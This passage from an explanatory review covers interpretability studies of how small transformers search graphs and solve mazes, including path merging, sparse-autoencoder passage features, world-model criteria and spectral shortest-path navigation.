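The set for v can hold either the nodes that v can reach or the nodes that can reach v. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, the researchers examined 100 graphs with lookahead 9 and found that nodes on the correct path mostly copied from one step earlier in layers 1 and 2, two steps earlier in layer 3 and four steps earlier in layer 4. These steps add up to a reach of 1, 2, 4 and 8 after successive layers, as in the table, except that each node collects its ancestors. The researchers read this as a search backwards from the goal. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, the first and fourth layers worked mostly backwards and the second and third mostly forwards. The researchers suspect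 that the direction depends on the random starting weights.

The logarithmic-depth construction by Merrill and Sabharwal uses the same idea but with far more token positions. It assigns a position to every triple of nodes i, k and j, and uses it to check whether i reaches k and k reaches j. For 41 nodes, that comes to 68,921 positions. The trained model had 128 tokens in total, so it must use a much more compact method, which is perhaps less exact.

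### Rebuilding the computation

To test the hypothesis, Saparov and colleagues developed a method that reconstructs the computation for one input at a time. It does not require a guess about the algorithm in advance. The steps are:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations, attention weights and logits.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight at the final position to zero, and separately raise it to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the logit of the model's answer by more than 0.4, mark that attention operation as important.
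3. Make the same changes in earlier layers, and mark the operations that affect either the answer or the important operations in the last layer.
4. For each important operation, find the input features it depends on. Replace a node's name with an unused name, or blank out a position, and measure how much the match between the two positions changes.
5. Work upwards from the first layer and keep an operation only if earlier explainable operations could have supplied the features it depends on. Then discard any operation that has no explainable route to the output.

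Step 2 raises the weights because some heads attended strongly to every position except one. The small weight at that position carried the information, so setting it to zero would have changed almost nothing.

Step 4 shows what the sets contain. Suppose node 1's position copies from node 3's position in layer 3. The method recomputes each side of the match separately. If renaming node 3 changes the result on node 1's side, then node 1's position already held information about node 3, and the layer used that information to select the position to copy from. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe.

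The method takes a lot of compute. A six-layer model has 98,304 attention weights for a 128-token input, and the number of model runs grows with the number of weights times the number of features to test. This is one reason the analysis covers only tiny models.

The researchers applied the method to 2,000 unseen inputs, 100 from the naive generator and 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19. They counted an input as explained if every node on the path from start to goal had an unbroken series of merges carrying its information from the first layer to the final position. For the model trained on the full balanced distribution, this held for between 92 and 99 per cent of inputs at each lookahead. For an untrained model with random weights, it held for only 5 per cent of inputs from the naive generator and at lookahead 1, and for none from lookahead 2 upwards, so the method does not find merging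 everywhere.

### Merging without a correct answer

The criterion for counting an input as "explained" is weaker than it sounds. At lookahead 5, the model trained on naive graphs gave the right answer 26 per cent of the time, yet the method counted 88 per cent of inputs as explained. At lookahead 17, the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 was right 53 per cent of the time, and the method counted 87 per cent of inputs as explained. A model can evidently merge information about the whole path into the final position and still choose the wrong node.

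The criterion also does not rule out other procedures. The analysis keeps only operations it can classify as merges or as copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside merging on some inputs. Unlike the causal scrubbing of the tree model, the computation-graph method does not measure how much of the model's performance the proposed mechanism explains. It provides good evidence that merging occurs and contributes to the model's accuracy, but not that merging accounts for all of it.

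Up to lookahead 4, the model trained on naive graphs was at least 93 per cent accurate, and the method explained at least 97 per cent of inputs. The model's failure at lookahead 5 may therefore come from a real search that stops too early rather than from a rule that ignores the connections to the goal.

No model carried out the ideal doubling either. A merge is maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. For example, if node 1 holds {1, 2} and node 2 holds {2, 3}, copying {2, 3} to node 1 is maximal, while copying only {2} adds nothing. In the model trained on the full balanced distribution, between 69 and 86 per cent of merges were maximal, depending on the test graphs.

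This helps to explain the failure beyond lookahead 14. A model that doubled its reach at every layer would need a reach of 16 to cover a lookahead of 12, and would then handle 13 to 16 without further training. But nothing in the training data rewarded perfect doubling. The training lookaheads stopped at 12, which is not a power of two, and the model had more layers than it needed, so it could waste some merges and still succeed. It learned a traversal with a limited range, fitted to the searches in its training data.

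### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random initialisations for each maximum graph size, with 236 million examples per run. They counted a run as converged if its training accuracy reached 99.5 per cent. The share of converged runs fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, interprets the published results as showing that under 20 per cent of runs converged for graphs of more than 40 nodes.

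Some of those models may have failed because they needed more training. The six-layer model that mastered graphs of up to 41 nodes had trained on almost four times as many examples, and in larger batches. Even so, a training method that works from one random initialization and fails from most others does not reliably produce a model that searches.

Adding parameters did not make the models learn the task reliably. With graphs of up to 31 nodes, the researchers compared models of 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, training each size from four starting points. The loss first fell to a plateau and, in successful runs, later dropped again as the model learned the task. Larger models reached the plateau sooner, but size had no clear relation to the time to the second drop. Models with a causal mask and rotary position embeddings, a design closer to that of current language models, had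 the same trouble with larger graphs. So did models that received each edge as a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", which turns path-finding into a simple form of proof search.

Frydenlund independently found the same pattern on star-shaped graphs, with a different optimiser, a causal mask and 100 million examples per run. Fewer runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and results varied widely between starting points. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual training set-up. But Frydenlund cautions against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general, since some of the difficulty may be specific to shuffled lists of meaningless nodes.

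Frydenlund also offers a different explanation of why the balanced graphs work. Besides removing shortcuts, they vary in shape and path length, which gives the model smaller versions of the same problem, so what it learns on short searches can support longer ones. Training on shortcut-free graphs that all have the same lookahead would help separate the two explanations.

When a transformer stores a fixed graph in its weights, the effect of model size depends on the graph's shape. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained models to say whether one node of a fixed graph could reach another. On a 100-node grid, larger models came close to 100 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. On 100 nodes split into ten separate chains, widening the node embeddings from 32 to 1,024 dimensions did not improve accuracy. Lengthening the ten chains so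 that the graph had 200 nodes or more raised accuracy from about 80 to nearly 100 per cent, because longer chains supply more training pairs. This setting does not test path merging on new graphs, but on the chains, too, more data helped and more parameters did not.

Saparov and colleagues' general conclusion that increasing scale will not lead to robust search is an extrapolation from a narrow range of model sizes. Sixty million parameters is very small for a language model, and they allow that much larger models might acquire the ability to search.

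### Letting the model write out its steps

A model that can write intermediate steps can spread the search over several forward passes. The researchers tried two ways of doing this. One was depth-first search, in which the model follows one branch to its end, then goes back to a node with an unvisited child. On the graph with edges 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, a model that has visited 8, 4 and 1 has to return to 8 and output 3.

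Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, up to 47 nodes. This fits *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, which proves that on dense graphs of N nodes a one-layer transformer needs a size (heads × width × precision) that grows as N², while N log N is enough for two layers. Even so, the trained models had more difficulty as the graphs grew. On 35-node graphs, larger models learned from fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that they used more in total.

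Returning to nodes visited much earlier was a separate problem. With standard training, a seven-layer model was always right when the next node followed directly from the last one visited, but its accuracy was 46 per cent when it had to go back three places and 15 per cent when it had to go back fifteen. Inserting blank tokens at random between the visited nodes during training raised accuracy at fifteen places to 87 per cent, but did not make larger graphs easier.

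The other variant, selection-inference, splits each step in two: the model selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names such a child. Again the models had trouble on larger graphs, and adding parameters did not help. Surprisingly, they did well at selection but poorly at naming the child, which requires no lookahead, only finding an edge from the selected node and checking that its end is not on the visited list. So at least part of the difficulty seems to be picking the right edge out of a long shuffled list. Frydenlund came to a related view, that the hard part is reconstructing a path from its edges rather than choosing between paths.

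Large reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of steps, also failed on complex path-finding problems in 2025. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues tested several of them in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025). On the hard part of an existing benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99 per cent and DeepSeek's R1 scored 96, but the average lookahead there was at most about 1.8. On new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, accuracy fell abruptly once the problems became complex enough. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the point where they failed doesn't show what current models can do. High benchmark scores can still mislead, because a graph with many nodes can be easy to search.

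### Curricula and loops

Saparov and colleagues suggested two possible remedies: a curriculum that moves from easy to hard examples, and looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly.

The evidence that curricula help comes from other tasks. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models to combine two, three or four facts in a single forward pass. The amount of training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, and a curriculum reduced this requirement but did not eliminate it. The number of layers needed grew linearly, as it would if a model looked up one fact per layer. Path merging would need fewer layers, but two to four steps is a narrow range for detecting the difference.

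*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result about curricula. It proves that training on trees of depth 1 and then depth 2 is enough for a model that explores a hidden tree one move at a time to learn a depth-first search that works on deeper trees. But this model never receives the whole graph and does not need to search it within one pass, so the proof doesn't show whether a curriculum would make path merging easier to learn.

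Looping a transformer's layers is a more direct way to add depth. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares models trained to decide whether one node can reach another within five steps. An ordinary transformer was 77 per cent accurate at six steps and no better than chance at eight or more. A model that reused its layers did modestly better, solving problems of up to eight steps.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain why adding loops eventually stops helping. They analysed a simplified attention block that learns which nodes of an undirected graph are connected. After t loops, its output is

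H = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E).

P is a matrix that spreads information from each node to its neighbours, and E is a matrix that treats every pair of nodes alike. Each loop triples the number of spreading steps. Training also sets γ. If the training graphs are not fully resolved at the training depth, γ ends up slightly below 1, which improves the fit at that depth but shrinks the part of the output that depends on the graph. Further loops compound the shrinkage until H is close to E, and the model then predicts connections between unconnected nodes. In one demonstration, a block trained with three loops on four-node paths recovered every connection in 16-node paths with six loops, but failed with fewer or more. Training with more loops moves γ closer to 1, which widens the useful range.

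## Do maze-solving transformers build a map of the maze, and do they use it?

Maze-solving transformers build a record of which cells connect, and in the two models where researchers have edited that record, the route often changed to match. Nobody has worked out how these models get from the record to the route. The maze studies have mostly examined how models represent the maze, whereas the work on trees and directed graphs concentrated on how models traverse them.

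### Reading a whole maze from one token

The first results came in December 2023 from the group that had published its guesses about maze transformers that May. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) described two models that read mazes as shuffled lists of passages, with one token per cell. The smaller model, called hallway, had about 1.2 million parameters and learned from mazes without forks, where the only real choice is which direction to start in. The larger had about 9.6 million parameters and learned from mazes with forks.

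The prompt ends with a marker that opens the path. Its position can draw on every earlier token, so it is a natural place to look for a map. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each side of each cell, to tell from the marker's vector alone whether that side has a wall. A probe reports a wall if

R(ℓ) · p(ℓ, x, y, d) > 0.5,

where R(ℓ) is the marker's vector after layer ℓ and p is the probe for side d of cell (x, y). In the larger model, these probes recovered more than 90 per cent of the maze, and they worked best at the second layer.

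The 90 per cent figure is slightly inflated because it includes the maze's outer boundary, where there is always a wall. Leaving out those 24 of the 144 cell sides in a six-by-six maze lowers it to 88 per cent. That is still far better than guessing. A full six-by-six tree has 35 open passages among 60 inner boundaries, so always answering "open" would be right only 58 per cent of the time.

The model's map was much more accurate than its paths. On new six-by-six mazes, 99.2 per cent of the larger model's paths ended at the goal, but only 84.0 per cent kept to open passages, so some reached the goal by going through walls. On seven-by-seven mazes, which were denser than its training mazes, the figures were 98.4 and 29.7 per cent. Either the map was wrong where the paths crossed walls, or the model had a correct map and didn't use it.

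The evidence that the map mattered was indirect. During training, probe accuracy improved fastest at about the same time as the model's performance. In a wider sweep, linear probes could decode the maze from the best models, but not from some others that also did well. Ivanitskiy and colleagues considered this evidence suggestive but incomplete.

### Heads that attend to open neighbours

The same study found what it called adjacency heads. The researchers measured how much each attention head in the hallway model contributed directly to the logit of the correct next cell, then looked at where the heads that contributed most attended. One head in a late layer attended mostly to cells one open passage away from the current cell.

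The head was not perfect, and across 200 mazes a little of its attention went to cells 3, 5 or more steps away, always an odd number. This is probably because it sometimes attends across walls. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every step changes colour, so two adjacent cells are always an odd number of steps apart, however long the open route between them. In the sample maze from the group's 2023 post, (3,1) is next to the goal at (3,2) but 21 steps away by the open route.

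An adjacency head could supply the legal moves but not select among them. In a corridor this hardly matters, because ruling out the cell just visited leaves one option. The hallway model was right 97.3 per cent of the time at points along the path, but only 71.5 per cent on its first move, when it had to pick a direction.

These two findings don't show that the head uses the map, because the head was in the hallway model, which had no clear linear map, and the map was in the larger model. The published version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), describes the evidence for adjacency heads as preliminary. A poster by Ivanitskiy and colleagues listed the causal role of these structures as an open question.

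The 2023 paper reported no interventions. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), disclosed that the earlier work had struggled to change the model's behaviour by editing along the probe directions. The follow-up looked for the map in a different place and used a method that did not assume what form the map took.

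### How a semicolon comes to hold a passage

Spies and colleagues trained many models and chose two for close study, both with six layers and about 19 million parameters. One used learned positions, where each place in the prompt has its own trained vector, and solved 96.6 per cent of mazes. The other used rotary positions, which encode how far apart two tokens are, and solved 94.3 per cent.

The training mazes were full five-by-five trees and sparser six-by-six ones, placed within a seven-by-seven lattice so that every lattice cell's token appeared during training.

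Each passage takes up four tokens in the prompt: a cell, a connecting symbol, another cell and a semicolon. The semicolon's position acts as a register token, like the commas in the tree model. For the passage between (4,4) and (4,5), the first layer works as follows:

1. At the semicolon, certain heads look back one and three tokens, where the two cells are.
2. Each head multiplies the cell's vector by its own weights and adds the result to the semicolon's vector.
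3. The semicolon's vector now contains a contribution from both cells, and this combination identifies the passage.

In symbols, what the heads write at the semicolon is

Σ a(h, c) · W(h) · t(c),

summed over the heads h and the two cells c, where t(c) is the cell's token vector, W(h) is the matrix that determines what head h writes, and a(h, c) is the attention head h pays to cell c.

All four first-layer heads in the rotary model do this, as do three of the eight in the learned-position model. Those three heads divide the cells by chessboard colour. One favours cells whose coordinates have an even sum, one favours cells with an odd sum, and the third mostly supplements the second on odd cells. Every passage joins an even cell to an odd one, so for the passage between (4,4) and (4,5), one head picks up (4,4) and another picks up (4,5), regardless of which comes first in the text.

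After about position 100 in the prompt, the learned-position model's heads attend five and seven tokens back instead, so each semicolon stores the passage before its own. A full five-by-five tree has 24 passages, which fill 96 tokens, so the change comes roughly where the list for such a maze ends. The heads' attention evidently depends on position in the prompt as well as on the tokens themselves.

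This first-layer step resembles the edge-joining in the tree model, but here the researchers also edited the joined edges one at a time.

### Finding a feature for each passage

To find out what information the semicolons encoded, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations after the first layer. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's error did not change. This is better evidence of an accurate reconstruction in the learned-position model, whose error rose from 6.35 to 8.61 when they replaced the activations with zeros. In the rotary model, replacing them with zeros raised the error only from 8.18 to 8.52, so even a mediocre reconstruction might have had little effect on the error.

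The researchers next had to match features to passages. Comparing mazes with and without a given passage worked for only some passages, because opening a passage can also change the route, which changes the features that track it. They therefore trained a decision tree for each passage. This is a classifier that applies a short series of yes-or-no tests, here on the strength of individual features at a semicolon. Each tree used 10,000 examples, half with the passage and half without, and the tests in the trained tree showed which features carried information about the passage.

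In the rotary model, each passage had a single feature that encoded it almost perfectly. The learned-position model used two features for each passage, a general one that appeared for all passages and a connection feature specific to that passage. A second autoencoder trained on the same model found the same two-part code.

Spies and colleagues used this code to explain the earlier failures. A probe learns one direction that separates "passage" from "no passage", and in a model with a two-part code that direction mixes the general feature with the specific one. Pushing along it changes both, which disturbs more than the passage in question. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and drawn from a different model. The edits may also have failed because of their position. The 2023 probes decoded the maze at the marker that opens the path, and an edit there could have no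 effect if later layers read the list of passages directly.

The researchers also compared the autoencoder's features with the attention analysis, because a good reconstruction is not enough on its own. They used the formula above to calculate what the heads should write for each passage, then measured whether it pointed in the same direction as the autoencoder's feature. In the learned-position model the match was excellent, but only after they combined the specific feature with −0.6 times the general one, and they chose −0.6 to maximise the match.

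Their other check did not need that adjustment. They replaced one head's output at the semicolon with its average output from 500 examples without the passage, then measured how much the passage's feature changed. In the learned-position model, features depended on the heads that handled the corresponding cells, in the same chessboard pattern. In the rotary model, replacing heads also changed the features, but the heads showed no clear specialisation. The evidence that the heads build the features is therefore stronger for the learned-position model, even though the rotary model has the simpler code.

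### Opening and closing passages from the inside

Because each passage had its own feature, the researchers could edit the model's representation of the maze without changing the prompt. They added a passage by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They made each edit at every semicolon, because a passage missing from the prompt has no semicolon of its own. They tested 200 examples per feature and counted an edit as successful if the model then behaved as though it had been given the altered maze.

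In one example, the rotary model received a maze with a wall between (1,2) and (1,3). Switching on feature 250, which encodes an open passage between those cells, changed the model's path. The path stayed the same when the model used the autoencoder's reconstructed activations without the feature switched on, so reconstruction alone did not cause the change.

Adding passages worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggested that the models may rely more on signs that a passage is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possible explanation is that the prompt still names the two cells after the researchers zero a feature, so a later layer could recover the passage from there. The prompt never states that a wall exists, so it contains no similar evidence against an added passage.

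The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from only one model. To test removal, the researchers gave the model a maze with an extra passage and then switched that passage off. The learned-position model could not solve mazes with the extra passage even before the edit, so every removal failed regardless of what the edit did.

The strength of the edit also mattered. Setting added features to a fixed value of 10 was mostly less effective than setting each feature to its own observed maximum, so some edits may have failed only because the chosen value was wrong.

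### Why the longer maze fails as text

The learned-position model fails when the prompt contains one more passage than it can handle as text. When the researchers instead added the extra passage by switching on its connection feature, the model used it correctly in 35 per cent of cases, even though both methods represent the same kind of maze.

Switching on a feature adds a passage without moving any tokens, whereas adding the passage to the prompt inserts four tokens and pushes the start, the goal and the path four places along. If the prompt is already as long as any in training, some tokens land in positions whose vectors training never adjusted, or adjusted only for a different part of the prompt. The first-layer heads use these vectors to find the cells one and three tokens back, so the record of the maze may be faulty before any later layer uses it.

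The internal edit succeeded in about a third of cases, so the later layers can sometimes find routes through a maze with an extra passage. At least part of the limit therefore lies in how the model encodes positions. The wider sweep supports this, since only models with rotary position embeddings solved any mazes longer than those in training. These embeddings partly avoid the problem because they represent "three tokens back" the same way anywhere in the prompt.

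This does not fully rule out a problem in the route-finding step. The edit failed about two times in three, perhaps because the researchers wrote the new passage onto semicolons that belonged to other passages, or perhaps because the later layers had trouble with it. The edit also added only one passage, so it gives little evidence about mazes twice the size.

### Is a list of passages a world model?

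Spies and colleagues define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of what it represents and has causal effects, a definition they took from Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The connection features meet both conditions because they correspond to the maze's passages and changing them changes the path.

Millière and Buckner also set out three conditions for an activation to represent something. It must carry information about the thing, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong. Decision trees establish that the features carry information, and the edits establish their influence. The edits also make the model act on a passage that isn't there, but the researchers introduced that error. It would be more persuasive if an unedited model went through a wall and its features marked that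 passage as open.

A more serious objection is that the record may be little more than a reformatted copy of the input. The prompt is already a list of passages, and after the first layer the semicolon tokens hold the same list in another form. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input would recover it. If a linear probe finds a map in the activations but another linear probe could find it in the prompt, the map fails this test, because the network did nothing interesting to produce it.

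The semicolon record does badly on this test. A linear probe on the last four tokens can detect whether they describe the passage between (4,4) and (4,5) by giving one point for each of the two cells and looking for a score of two.

The whole-maze vector from 2023 is stronger evidence, because a network must combine tokens to make the maze's passages linearly readable from one vector. Suppose four cells form a square, with P and Q on top and S and R below them. One maze has the passages P–Q and R–S, and another has P–S and R–Q. If we list each maze's passages in both orders, each cell appears in each position as often for one maze as for the other. Any linear score of the tokens therefore has the same total over the two lists for both mazes, so it cannot reliably tell whether P–Q is open.

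All the causal evidence is for the semicolon record. No published edit shows that the whole-maze vector affects the route. Editing the semicolon record redirects the path, which rules out an idle copy that later layers ignore. But the record could still be a copy that the model uses, because editing one would redirect the path too. The claim of a causal world model therefore holds in a modest sense, under the definition the researchers chose. The features record which neighboring cells have no wall between them, and nobody has found an internal record of which cells are connected by longer paths.

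### From the map to the route

Neither paper identifies the procedure that turns the map into a route. A route through a five-by-five tree maze can be up to 24 steps long, so a six-layer model couldn't trace the longest routes by following one passage per layer. The models might merge paths, eliminate dead ends or rely on the general direction of the goal, and the published evidence is compatible with any of these.

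The most detailed proposal since then comes from Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*. They trained a three-layer transformer on mazes it could learn about only from a record of somebody exploring them. Each token in this record holds one move, including the reward if there was one. The model then receives its current location and has to output the best action. The test maze was a binary tree with 127 locations, and the best action is to go back towards the root from all but a few of them. Only at the six locations on the way from the root down to the reward does the model have to choose a branch. Fang and Rajan suggest that it works like this:

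1. As it processes the record, the model joins moves together, working outwards from the reward, and marks those on the path between the reward and the root.
2. When it receives its location, it looks for marked moves that involve that location.
3. If it finds any, it reads the correct branch from them. If not, it goes back towards the root.

Restricting the last layer to moves involving the current location did not change the model's output, but allowing it only unmarked moves made the output worse. Probes could identify which moves were on the path. They improved first for moves close to the reward or very far from it, and later for those in between, where the answer depends on joining more moves.

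Marking the path counts as internal search under the broad definition used here, although the model does it before it knows where it will start. Fang and Rajan found no sign of route planning once the location arrived, because the model still chose correctly when it could not attend to the locations along the way. The proposal is plausible, but changing a mark and seeing the model take the other branch would be stronger evidence than probes and restricted attention. Heading for the root by default is also a shortcut that suits this particular maze.

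*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a good map and good route-finding need not develop together. The researchers trained GPT-2 models on four-by-four grids with new names for the cells each time. One model learned to continue random walks, and others learned to output shortest paths after reading a walk. The researchers then erased the direction words, such as NORTH, from the activations at different layers. On loops of four or more steps, the random-walk model failed when the directions were erased in early layers but was always right when they were erased at layer 8 or later. By then the model had already computed each cell's position and no longer needed the directions.

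The shortest-path models, which planned routes, kept depending on the direction words through all 12 layers. They had no map comparable to the self-sufficient one in the model that had never had to plan a route. Baumgartner and colleagues could not explain what happened in the middle layers.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, separated the map from its use more directly, in a model that had learned the streets of Manhattan. The model had an accurate internal street map and a separate internal signal for the direction of the destination. Disabling that signal left its moves legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations. However, the streets were the same in every prompt, so the model stored the map in its weights rather than building it from context.

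Studies of models that solve mazes from images have produced suggestive visualizations but have not identified a circuit. The intermediate outputs of *TACIT*, a maze transformer from February 2026, seemed to show the whole path emerging at once. In *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), a recurrent model's attention instead moved along the path as it worked on a 39-by-39 maze. That model got 61.6 per cent of full routes right, compared with 37.4 per cent for its predecessor. The visualizations do not establish how either model chose its route.

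A transformer trained on a simpler puzzle can have both a map and a part that uses it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* reports that an eight-layer transformer trained on Sudoku solutions represents the board by its rows, columns and boxes, and that a small group of neurons in its last layer detects naked singles, the cells where only one digit is possible. Detecting a naked single depends only on one cell and its row, column and box, whereas the right choice at a fork in a maze can depend on a wall 20 steps away.

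## Can a model find short paths without tracing them?

A model can find short paths without tracing them if it gives each node or edge a position in a space where distance approximates distance on the graph. At each step, it only has to compare the possible moves and take the one that looks nearest to the goal, which is a greedy rule because it doesn't involve planning beyond the next move. The positions can depend on the shape of the whole graph, but the model doesn't trace routes through the graph to choose a move.

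In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) proposed that small transformers can find short paths through unseen graphs without tracing the paths. They trained two-layer models to output shortest paths through connected, undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes, with loops allowed. The models reached 99.42 per cent accuracy on about 500,000 test queries. The test graphs differed from the training graphs in both structure and labels but were no larger.

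Two layers are enough, which is surprising because the shortest paths had up to nine edges. In two layers, deduction heads could climb only one edge and path merging could reach two. One-layer models failed.

The models also learned in a different order from the tree model, which learned the nodes near the goal first. These models learned single-edge paths first, and then their accuracy on all longer paths rose together. A procedure that adds one edge at a time would more naturally improve on shorter paths before longer ones.

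### Where the second layer looks

In the prompt, a marker follows the two nodes of each edge. These markers serve as register tokens, like the semicolons in the maze models. Cohen and colleagues inspected the second layer's attention by hand and found that some heads attend to the markers of edges that touch the current node, while others attend to the markers of edges that touch the goal.

In the four-head model, the first kind of head gave edges at the current node an average normalised weight of 0.75, against 0.029 for other edges. The second kind gave edges at the goal 0.868, against 0.036 for the rest. The pattern was much weaker in the two-head model, where the heads favoured these edges by factors of only 2.9 and 1.9. A model with a single head also learned the task, so learning it doesn't require a separate head for each job.

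The head for the current node gave less weight to the edge the model had just used, which probably helps keep the model from turning back. Both heads were less selective on paths of two or three nodes. On the shortest paths, the model may just look up whether an edge joins the start to the goal.

### Giving edges coordinates

The attention patterns don't show how the model chooses among the edges at the current node. Cohen and colleagues therefore compared the vectors at the edge markers after the first layer with a standard set of edge coordinates from spectral graph theory, which describes graphs through the eigenvectors of matrices.

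It begins with the line graph, which has one node for each edge of the original graph and connects two nodes if their original edges share an endpoint. The chain 1-2-3-4-5 has the edges 1-2, 2-3, 3-4 and 4-5, so its line graph is a chain of four nodes.

The next step is to write down the line graph's normalised Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2).

A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each joined pair and 0 elsewhere. D lists each node's degree, which is its number of neighbours, along the diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. In the example the degrees are 1, 2, 2 and 1, which gives:

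| | 1-2 | 2-3 | 3-4 | 4-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2 | 1 | −0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-3 | −0.707 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3-4 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.707 |
| 4-5 | 0 | 0 | −0.707 | 1 |

An eigenvector is a list of numbers v that the matrix only rescales, so that Lv = λv, and λ is its eigenvalue. For this matrix,

λ = Σ (vᵢ/√dᵢ − vⱼ/√dⱼ)² / Σ vᵢ²,

where the upper sum runs over joined pairs and d is the degree. A small λ therefore means that neighbours have similar values, after an adjustment for degree. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and in a connected graph its eigenvector reflects only the degrees. The second eigenvector, known as the Fiedler vector, is the first to say anything about layout. For the chain it has eigenvalue 0.5 and gives the four edges the values 1, 0.707, −0.707 and −1, so the order of the values matches the order of the edges.

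### Navigating by distance

The algorithm that Cohen and colleagues built from these coordinates is called Spectral Line Navigation. At each step it

1. collects the coordinates of the edges at the current node and of those at the goal;
2. measures the distance from each edge in the first set to each edge in the second;
3. finds the closest pair and crosses the edge that belongs to the current node.

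To get from node 2 to node 5 on the chain, the algorithm needs the distance to edge 4-5, the only edge at the goal:

| Current node | Distances to edge 4-5 | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1-2: 2.000; 2-3: 1.707 | 3 |
| 3 | 2-3: 1.707; 3-4: 0.293 | 4 |
| 4 | 3-4: 0.293; 4-5: 0 | 5 |

At node 2, the comparison uses only edges 1-2, 2-3 and 4-5. It leaves out edge 3-4, which the route must cross, although that edge helped determine the values of the others.

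One coordinate isn't always enough. In a ring of six nodes, numbered in order, two eigenvectors share the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. One of them gives the edges 1-2, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5, 5-6 and 6-1 the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. This flattens the ring onto a line, so the edges 2-3 and 6-1 get the same value. If the start is node 2 and the goal is node 6, the algorithm crosses 2-3 and starts along the longer route. With the second eigenvector as another coordinate, the distance to 6-1 is 1.73 from 2-3 but only 1 from 1-2, so the algorithm correctly moves to node 1.

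Spectral Line Navigation found the shortest path in 99.32 per cent of the test cases, almost the same as the model's score. The second eigenvector alone was enough for roughly 80 per cent of graphs, and Cohen and colleagues used more for the others. They report how many eigenvectors the algorithm needed to find the shortest path, which suggests that they chose the number for each graph by checking the answers. If so, the algorithm had help that the transformer did not.

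### How well do the coordinates match?

For each of 10,000 test samples, Cohen and colleagues computed two lists of distances between pairs of edges, one from the eigenvectors and one from the model's edge vectors, reduced to their principal components (the directions in which they vary most). They compared the lists by cosine similarity, where 1 means the two are proportional. The best values were 0.928, 0.907 and 0.909 for the models with one, two and four heads, each with four eigenvectors and four components. The eight-head model's best was 0.826, with seven eigenvectors and 20 components. In a separate check of the four-head model on 100 graphs, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.92.

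These figures describe an average over 100 copies of each graph, with the nodes relabelled and the edges reshuffled. The averaging was necessary because a marker cannot use edges that come later in the prompt. The first marker, for example, can use only one edge. In a real forward pass, the model therefore works with rougher coordinates than those in the comparison, and the match for a single prompt could be much lower.

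A much simpler encoding would also produce a correlation. Suppose each marker holds only the sum of its two nodes' vectors, and that all node vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Two edges that share a node are then 1.41 apart, and any other two are 2 apart. On the five-node chain, these distances have a correlation of 0.83 with the distances from the second eigenvector, even though they depend only on whether two edges share a node. Cohen and colleagues did not compare the model with such a baseline.

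The architecture gives some reason to take the simpler code seriously. Every edge marker enters the first layer as the same vector, so the first layer's attention cannot single out the edges that share a node with the marker's own edge. It can collect the two nodes just before the marker, along with a general mix of earlier tokens. An exact eigenvector calculation therefore seems unlikely. The later layer might still use approximate coordinates, or it might do more of the computation than the proposed algorithm assigns to it.

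### A prediction about model size

Cohen and colleagues also used their account to predict when training would fail. The Laplacian of the line graph has one row and one column for every edge, so they argued that a model needs a hidden dimension larger than the number of edges to represent the matrix fully. A graph of 10 nodes has at most 45 edges. As predicted, models with a hidden dimension of 64 or more learned the task, and a model with 32 did not. The smaller model did learn when the training graphs were limited to 15 or 25 edges, but it failed when the limit was 35.

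This result could easily have turned out otherwise, so it is better evidence than another correlation would have been. But it isn't specific to spectral coordinates, because any method that has to keep all the edges of a graph distinct in one vector would run out of room at about the same point. The argument also fits poorly with the other results. The match with the eigenvectors was best at four components for most of the models, and the algorithm usually needed only one eigenvector. If a few coordinates are enough, it isn't clear why the model should need room for the full matrix.

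If the requirement is real, the method would scale poorly to dense graphs. A graph with n nodes can have up to n(n − 1)/2 edges, which is 190 for 20 nodes and 4,950 for 100.

### The earlier finding on a single graph

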